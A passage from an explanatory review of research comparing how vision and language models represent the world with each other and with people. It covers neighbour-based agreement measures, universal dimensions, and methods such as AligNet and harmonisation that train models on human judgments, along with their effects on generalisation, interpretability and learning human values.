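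The neighbour measure has its own problem, because finding ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest items to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a large one, the image model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

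Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. That agrees with Koepke and colleagues' view that the test becomes finer. But pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Fine distinctions are therefore clear enough to compare, and image and language models seem to draw them differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words.

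Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. The newer models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge but did not agree correspondingly more with image models, so they did not continue the 2024 trend.

### Where image and language models agree

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this agreement and asked whether better captions would restore the trend. They used the same measure, with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

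Agreement between the models appeared mainly in later layers but never peaked in the last one. On the Wikipedia pictures, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B matched best at layers 21 and 30 respectively, with a score of 0.143. The agreement also occupied a small part of each model's representation space. Reducing the language models' embeddings from 1,536–5,120 dimensions to about 100 preserved most of the agreement.

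The trend with capability depended on the captions. Across 21 language models, Herbst and colleagues correlated agreement with DINOv3 with scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

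Because the shortened captions worked nearly as well, Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to how clean and informative the descriptions are rather than their length. The comparison is imprecise because, with 21 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, which includes the Wikipedia result. The collections also contain different pictures. On DOCCI, agreement also rose with scores on science questions (0.73) but had no significant relation to scores on the mathematics test GSM8K, so agreement does not track capability in general.

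To show how large the agreement is, they compared separately trained image and language models with models trained on images and text together:

| Models compared | Wikipedia | COCO (short human captions) | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, image and text sides | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP, image and text sides | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, image and text sides | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
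| Best separately trained image and language models | – | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| Two image models or two language models | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs beat CLIP. This is not very surprising, because CLIP is trained to place a picture near its own caption, not to give pictures and captions the same neighbours. The gap between the separately trained pairs and pairs of models of the same kind is more informative, and it remained at every caption length.

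These scores compare models with each other, not with people. People still influence the scores indirectly, because a human-written caption records what someone found worth mentioning in a picture. When a language model and an image model agree about such captions, part of that agreement may come from the people who wrote them.

### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's representations likewise depend on the constraints of its senses, surroundings, goals, body and resources. A network's constraints include its design, training data and objective. On this view, systems develop similar representations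 where their constraints overlap, but they do not all converge on a single best one.

Both hypotheses allow for partial agreement between models and humans today, but they explain the remaining differences in different ways. If there is one best representation, the differences are errors and should shrink as models improve. If Bosch and colleagues are right, many of the differences are systematic and useful, and they will persist for as long as the systems have different needs, even if models gain more capacity and data.

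Bosch and colleagues cite differences between species, between people with different experience, and between people and networks. The differences between species are a weak objection to Huh and colleagues, who already accept that systems that receive different information need not converge. The differences between people and image models are a stronger objection, because both receive pictures of the same objects.

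Skeptics' strongest argument is that the models researchers have compared could agree with one another and with people because they cover only a narrow range of the possible systems. Most learned from photographs people took, categories people named or text people wrote, and developers chose designs and objectives that suit human purposes. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train networks with very different data, senses and goals, and see whether the agreement remains.

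The Umwelt hypothesis also needs such tests. Without them it can explain any result, because researchers can attribute agreement to shared constraints and disagreement to different ones. It makes a prediction only when they say in advance which constraints should matter.

Even complete agreement between representations would not show that models had represented reality accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations, and that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Models trained on similar data could also share distortions.

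### What models share with people

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, tested whether the structure that image models share is also human-like. They used 162 models and 22,248 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each model, they computed a table S of the similarities between all pictures and approximated it with 50 dimensions, on which every picture has a value of zero or more:

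S ≈ WWᵀ

They then matched each dimension with one dimension in every other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine similarity between it and its matches, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated fits to the same model typically reached 0.84.

People who looked at the pictures for each dimension found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but described 80% of the most universal ones as semantic or as both semantic and visual. Models with more universal dimensions agreed more with people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76.

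Universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and the number of parameters (0.08). In this set, the models most like other models were also most like people, but they were not the most accurate or the largest. This fits the earlier finding that classification accuracy barely predicts agreement with people about objects.

The correlation of 0.76 may overstate the link. The set includes 25 networks trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise from a picture, and all had low universality. If they also match people poorly, they could produce much of the correlation. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half predicted 37%, a reliable but small difference (chance is 33%). The less universal dimensions contributed just as much to how similar objects are within the models,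 so a model can share human-like dimensions with other models and still represent objects largely in its own way.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the idea that more capable models become more human-like. In its main analysis, which used the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks, the more accurate models predicted human fMRI responses better and were also more similar to the best model.

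Yu and colleagues connect all three properties to local intrinsic dimension, which measures in how many directions the points around a given point spread out. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours, and on a flat surface it quadruples it. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from K neighbours is

dimension = 1 / [average of ln(T_K / T_j) for j = 1 to K − 1]

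Models with a lower local dimension were more accurate, more similar to the best model and better at predicting brain responses. Larger models had lower dimensions, with a correlation of −0.76 between dimension and the logarithm of the number of parameters. These results don't show that a lower dimension causes the agreement with the best model or the brain, because size and accuracy changed together across these models, and either could affect dimension and agreement separately. For brain responses, the wider comparison also used neighbourhoods of 1,000 images, which are too large to be very local.

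Yu and colleagues' results probably conflict with those of Mahner and colleagues because the studies used different models and measures. Larger and better-trained versions of the same design may well become more alike, but across 162 very different models, other differences can hide such a trend. Yu and colleagues also used regression, a more flexible measure. When they added other designs, the trends weakened but remained, and models still agreed much more within a family than between families.

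In other comparisons too, the effect of capability on human-likeness depends on the kind of model and the test. Larger language models gave somewhat more human-like word ratings, but among the most accurate image models, predictions of macaque neurons' responses stopped improving or got worse as accuracy rose.

### What changes when only the training changes

Released models usually differ in several ways at once. To isolate a cause, researchers can train networks that differ in only one respect. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) did this for two kinds of objective in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. Discriminative training teaches a network which label fits an image, while generative training teaches it which images are likely.

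Their networks do both with the same outputs. A network gives image x a score s_y for each label y, and

P(label y | image x) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s)

P(image x) ∝ Σ exp(s)

where both sums run over all the labels. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the choice of label unchanged, so the network can use the overall level of the scores to represent how likely the image is. The researchers trained 11 versions to maximise

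(1 − α) × average log P(label | image) + α × r × average log P(image)

where r keeps the two parts on a comparable scale. With α = 0 the training is purely discriminative, and with α = 1 it is purely generative.

An intermediate value of α matched people best on all six comparisons. The best value was about 0.3 for matching the image regions that people find important, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, 0.6 for judging small distortions, and 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about labels.

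The gloss result revises one from 2021, when Storrs and others reported that an unsupervised generative network predicted people's gloss judgments better than a supervised classifier did. Those two networks also differed in architecture. When the architecture was held fixed, the purely discriminative version predicted the judgments better than the purely generative one, and the even mixture did better than both of the 2021 networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that architecture confounded the earlier comparison. Alternatively, the 2021 network may have used a better form of generative training, since the newer method only approximates the probability of an image and is hard to keep stable.

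The poor results at α = 1 are partly due to the training setup, because a network that never learns labels cannot do well on tests that require them. The finding that adding some generative training to a classifier made it more human-like is more informative, but it comes from a single type of network. On distorted images, the networks with mixed training still matched people's errors less well than large image generators did.

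Networks that perform equally well can still have different internal representations if they were trained differently. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that reached similar accuracy on handwritten digits but kept traces of their earlier training in their representations, even after 50,000 updates. Because the networks were small, the results don't establish how large the effect is in modern models.

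The table separates these experiments from comparisons of existing models.

| Possible cause | Evidence from controlled training | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mixed training made classifiers more human-like. Among 23 networks with the same design and data, those trained on semantic tasks had the most universal dimensions. | Contrastive training had no reliable advantage in universality among ten self-supervised networks. |
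| Training data | Small networks kept traces of their training history. | More data went with more agreement among ConvNeXt models, but not with more universal dimensions in a comparison of six models with six others. |
| Size | None in these studies | Larger ConvNeXt models agreed more with one another and with the brain. Size was unrelated to universality across 162 models. |
| Architecture | None in these studies, although untrained language models already resembled one another | Models agreed more within a family, but design had no reliable effect on universality. |

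The evidence is therefore strongest for the training objective. Size is central to the Platonic hypothesis, but none of these studies compared people with networks that differed only in size. The null result for the amount of training data is also weak, because it comes from only twelve models and could have missed a moderate effect. The null result for architecture comes from 64 models, but its 95% confidence interval allows architecture to explain up to 29% of the variation in universality.

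## Training models on human judgments and what it changes

If the training objective shapes how a model represents the world, adding human judgments to the objective may make those representations more human-like. Unlike linear probing, this training changes the network itself, so it can also affect how well the network does other tasks.

### How AligNet works

The THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photographs, which is very little material for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed a method called AligNet to get around this. They train one model to imitate people and then use it to label as many new triplets as they need:

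1. **Fit a teacher.** They take embeddings x from a large image-text network, SigLIP, and learn a transformation x′ = Wx + b that predicts people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. A penalty on W helps to preserve each image's nearest neighbours.
2. **Group new images.** They apply the transformation to the ImageNet training images and sort the results into clusters with k-means.
3. **Build triplets.** Each triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another.
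4. **Label the triplets.** The softmax rule turns the teacher's three similarities into a probability for each choice. These probabilities are called soft labels, because they record how close the decision was as well as its result.
5. **Fine-tune students.** They adjust the weights of other networks until their probabilities match the teacher's.

Step 5 minimises

average over triplets of Σ p log(p / q) + λ × (change in the weights)²

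where p is the teacher's probability for a choice, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three choices. Suppose the teacher gives the choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both favour the same image, but the first term is still 0.36, because the student is too confident. The second term keeps the student close to its original weights, so that it doesn't lose the fine detail it has already learned.

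The teacher model matched 61.7% of human choices in the THINGS test data, so the student models learn from a good but imperfect imitation of human judgments.

### Agreement with people after fine-tuning

On the broad distinctions in Levels, the fine-tuned models scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, while no unmodified vision model had scored above 57.4%. ViT-L's score nearly doubled. The gains on fine distinctions were smaller. The fine-tuned models scored between 58.9% and 62.9% on these, still below the 65.9% agreement between people, and DINOv1, which had been the best model, did not improve. Each training triplet includes an image from a different cluster, so the training contains few comparisons within a narrow category, which may be why it helped less with fine distinctions.

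On category boundaries, the captioning model CapPa's score rose from 70.4% to about 93%. ViT-L's score fell from 93.7% to 93.2%, although the paper lists this as a small improvement.

The models' scores on broad distinctions are higher than the 61.9% agreement between people because the researchers score a model against the majority answer of all five people, but each person against the majority of the other four. If four people pick the cat and one picks the starfish, a model that picks the cat scores 100%, while the group scores 80%. If they split three to two, the model can still score 100%, but the group can score at most 60%.

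The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

Some of the other gains are smaller than they sound. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that image classifiers' correlation with people's arrangements of photographs increased up to 14-fold, but it started close to zero.

Mahner and colleagues tested nine AligNet models separately in their 2026 study of the dimensions that vision models share. Average agreement with THINGS choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, but the teacher model had learned from THINGS, so this is not an independent test. The models also predicted activity in inferotemporal cortex better, with the average correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40. This result is more telling because AligNet uses no brain data. In eight of the nine models, the dimensions also became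 more universal.

### Performance on other tasks

To find out whether the new structure is useful, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' embeddings before and after fine-tuning. In the hardest test, they gave the classifier only one labelled example of each class. Across ten collections of images, including birds, flowers and scenes, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on pictures of pets rose to 2.7 times its original level.

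Fine-tuning also helped when the test images differed from the training images. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a model learns a category from some of its subtypes and has to recognise others. For example, it might learn "dog" from terriers and be tested on poodles. All the models improved on all four benchmarks. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier.

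These results fit the idea that broad structure helps a model generalise. But the students could also have gained from the teacher's other knowledge, since it had learned from a very large collection of images and text before it saw any human choices. The eight cases without an improvement show that human-like structure does not always help.

### Matching the regions people use

An earlier method, harmonisation, uses a different kind of human data. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks to rely on the image regions that people had highlighted in the ClickMe game. The loss has three parts:

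classification error + λ₁ × Σ ‖(network's map)⁺ − (human map)⁺‖ + λ₂ × Σ weight²

The researchers rescale the network's gradient map and the human map to the same mean and spread, keep only the above-average regions (marked ⁺), and compare the maps at several resolutions. The first sum runs over these resolutions.

After a vision transformer was trained on the human maps, its match with them rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and the model labelled ImageNet photographs about 4% more accurately. Among the 84 networks without this training, the best match was 38%, and half did no better than a control that ignored the picture and always used the average human map, which is brightest in the centre.

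The training directly rewards matching the human maps, so a better match is unsurprising. Fel and colleagues also ran a test that the training did not target. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in a picture and gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether it showed an animal. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. The harmonised networks therefore seem to have learned more about how people recognise objects than just which pixels to highlight.

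One weakness of the ClickMe maps as a standard is that players may have learned to highlight what helped their partner, a neural network, recognise the picture. But harmonised models also matched people better on 200 pictures from Clicktionary, a version of the game with two human players.

### Whether the gains carry over to learning

A model that matches people on one kind of judgment may not match them on another. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this with two learning tasks. In one, 91 people saw 120 pictures and worked out which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. In the other, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn rewards. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related an object was. No picture appeared twice, so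 people had to generalise. The researchers trained simple linear models on each network's embeddings of the same sequence of pictures and checked how well these models predicted people's choices.

They compared ordinary networks with versions aligned to humans by one of three methods. The first was harmonisation. The second was gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet that transforms embeddings to fit THINGS choices while preserving each image's neighbours. The third was DreamSim, which fine-tunes networks on people's judgments of synthetic images.

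Harmonisation and gLocal made the networks more accurate at the tasks on average. None of the three methods consistently improved the match with people's choices, and DreamSim made it worse. gLocal had an advantage because the tasks' hidden rules came from the THINGS data it had learned from.

Overall, networks that matched the ClickMe maps better tended to match people's choices in the learning tasks less well, with a correlation of −0.48. Using the same parts of a picture as people do is evidently different from organising objects by the same properties, so researchers need to choose human data that suit the behaviour they want.

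### Training without human judgments

Models can also learn broad structure without similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* offers a much cheaper method and compares training on eight classes with training on 1,000. To create the eight classes, the researchers took CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet pictures, found the three directions along which the embeddings vary most, and split the pictures in half along each one. They then trained networks from scratch to predict each picture's class.

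Networks trained on coarse classes matched people's similarity structure in THINGS better than any of the ordinary models in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Even with only 10,000 pictures, they did better than a network trained on 1,000 classes and the full set of about a million pictures. Classes based on raw pixels did not work, so the type of class matters as well as the number.

People still influence this method indirectly, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. The researchers therefore made eight classes by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these eight classes matched people better than the one trained on 1,000 classes, but not as well as the one trained on classes from CLIP.

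The published comparison covers ordinary classifiers, self-supervised networks and image-text models but not AligNet, so it does not show whether training on coarse classes works better. Eight classes are also too few to teach a network to tell a terrier from a poodle, which the network AligNet starts from can already do.

### Training multimodal language models

AligNet changes the embeddings of vision models. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, instead trained models that take in pictures and answer in words. They started from the 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had fitted to the THINGS choices. For each triplet, they identified the dimension that most affected the predicted choice. A language model wrote a short explanation based on that dimension, for example that two of the objects are metallic. Finally, they fine-tuned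 three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model to produce the explanation followed by the human choice.

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model matched in 453,642 new triplets. The noise ceiling is 68.7%.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

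Step-by-step reasoning, which requires no training, accounts for most of the improvement over an immediate answer. Fine-tuning added 3 to 5 points for the two smaller models but less than one for the largest. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reached 56.6% with step-by-step reasoning alone on a sixth of the triplets, and 59.3% after fine-tuning. All these scores are at least about 10 points below the ceiling.

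E and colleagues argue that their models learn why people choose as they do, as well as what they choose. But the explanations come from a statistical model of the choices, put into words by a language model, and not from the people themselves. To support the claim, one would need to compare these models with others trained on the same choices without explanations. Naming the most important dimension in the prompt lowered the untrained 4B model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%.

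Among tests of other abilities, scores rose by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, which asks university-level questions with images, and fell by up to 3.6 points on MMBench, a more general test. The MMMU gain may have little to do with human similarity, because about three quarters of the training examples were ordinary image tasks.

The models' activations also became more similar to fMRI recordings of people viewing natural scenes. The researchers describe any decreases in similarity as negligible, but they replaced them with a value close to zero before drawing their brain maps, so the maps cannot show where the match got worse.

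### Does a lack of alignment make learning harder?

These experiments change a model and measure the effects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, approached the question from theory and then compared existing models. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cat than to a chair?" The student interprets each answer using its own representation. If the two disagree about such comparisons with probability ε, each answer carries only

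C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, so the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one.

| Comparisons on which they agree | Usable bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | Learning is impossible |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The relation is U-shaped because a student with access to its rate of agreement with the teacher can reverse every answer if the two usually disagree. At 50% agreement, the answers provide no information.

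Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. The models most similar to people were the best at learning new classes from a few examples, followed by the least similar models, and those in the middle did worst. A model's distance from the average level of alignment with people explained about 20% of the differences between models in learning from one example per class. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rated photographs.

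The pattern was similar on ImageNet-A. The five most human-like models labelled 60% of the pictures correctly, compared with 31% for the five least human-like and 10% for the five closest to average human-likeness. These raw figures exaggerate the effect, because the groups also differ in general ability. With accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures held constant, distance from the average explained at most 6% of the differences in accuracy on ImageNet-A.

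The data support the upper half of the U better than the lower half. In theory, the low point is where a model and people agree on half of the comparisons, but the statistical test measured distance from the average model, which need not be at that point. The least human-like models may learn well because they include particular families, such as BEiT, a group of self-supervised transformers that had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. These models may have good features that people don't use. They are unlikely to learn well because they reverse human judgments.

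If the U-shaped curve is real, a small increase in alignment could make a model worse by moving it into the middle of the curve. AligNet's results suggest that a large increase usually helps, even for classifiers that started with very low alignment. These results are also better evidence of cause and effect, because they come from comparing the same network before and after training.

### Can people understand the features?

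A human-like organisation might also help people understand what a model has learned. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people described features in words as well as locating them in pictures. The researchers scored how well each description fitted the pictures that activated the feature and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

More capable models were not easier to understand. On both tasks, the four newer general-purpose models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) did worse than an ordinary classifier of the same size. Across all six models, no measure of interpretability was significantly related to accuracy at classifying pictures, dividing them into regions or identifying which parts belong to the same object. But with only six models, a relation would have to be very strong to reach significance, so a moderate one in either direction remains possible.

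Descriptions fitted the pictures better in models that agreed more with people on the broad THINGS distinctions (a correlation of 0.85) and in models whose features responded to small, well-defined parts of a picture (0.99). Using the same image regions as people was not significantly related to interpretability, which gives little reason to expect harmonisation to make features easier to understand. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they understood the features, since they were most confident about those of DINOv2, which came last or second to last on every measure of understanding.

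Colin and colleagues suggest training on odd-one-out judgments to make features more interpretable. Their correlations make this reasonable to test but do not show that it would work, because the six models differ in many other ways.

### Learning human values

A model that organises actions as people do might learn more quickly which ones people approve of. If someone objects when it steals sweets, it should avoid other kinds of theft without having to try each one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were.

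The researchers built simple learning programs and gave each one a fixed table of similarities between the actions. The tables came from 20 language models, either from distances between embeddings or from ratings that GPT models gave when prompted. In the first phase, each program had 1,000 turns and could use only 25 of the actions. On every turn, it picked one of several actions and received a score close to the human rating. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

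A program predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar actions it already knows. In one version of the mathematics,

predicted scores = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the known scores, K the similarities among the known actions, and K* the similarities between known and new actions. Errors in K* do more damage than errors in K, both in the theory and in the results.

Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher scores, chose fewer actions rated below 50, and did better on the new actions. The same was true for most of ten other ratings, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. In a control test that rewarded the length of the description, the human similarities were not the best ones to use, so they are not better for every purpose.

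The evidence has important limits. The 20 models ranged from Doc2Vec, an early text-embedding method, to GPT-4o, so the more human-like ones may have done better because they represent language better in general. In a separate simulation, Wynn and colleagues controlled alignment directly by corrupting the similarities. But they had calculated those similarities from the moral scores, so a perfectly aligned program was given much of the answer and was almost guaranteed to benefit.

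The task was also very simple. The programs received a clear numerical score after each action, and their actions had no other consequences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises this general approach, arguing that reducing values to a single number discards the hierarchical relations between them. Above all, the programs pursued high ratings because the researchers had built them to, so the experiment tests how quickly a system can learn what people approve of, not whether it will act on that knowledge. Wynn and colleagues advise against using their data to judge whether a model is safe or moral.

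### Whose judgments the models copy

Training on human judgments can also give models human faults. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models could reflect or even amplify social biases in the data, although they did not measure this. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgments contain errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may be undesirable. In some fields, human intuition is the wrong standard. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for example, should match the physics, whether or not its representations resemble a person's.

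The judgments also come from particular groups of people. Wynn and colleagues collected their ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the THINGS choices come from online workers. AligNet spreads the influence of one such group to every student model, because a single teacher model fitted to THINGS labels the students' training data.

Averaging also hides differences between individuals. Li and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between people as information instead of noise. AligNet's soft labels partly do this, because they preserve how divided people were, but they don't record who disagreed with whom. If half of the participants always picked one image and the other half always picked another, the label would be the same as if everyone were undecided between the two. Telling these cases apart requires many judgments from each person, which are hard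 to collect at the scale training requires.
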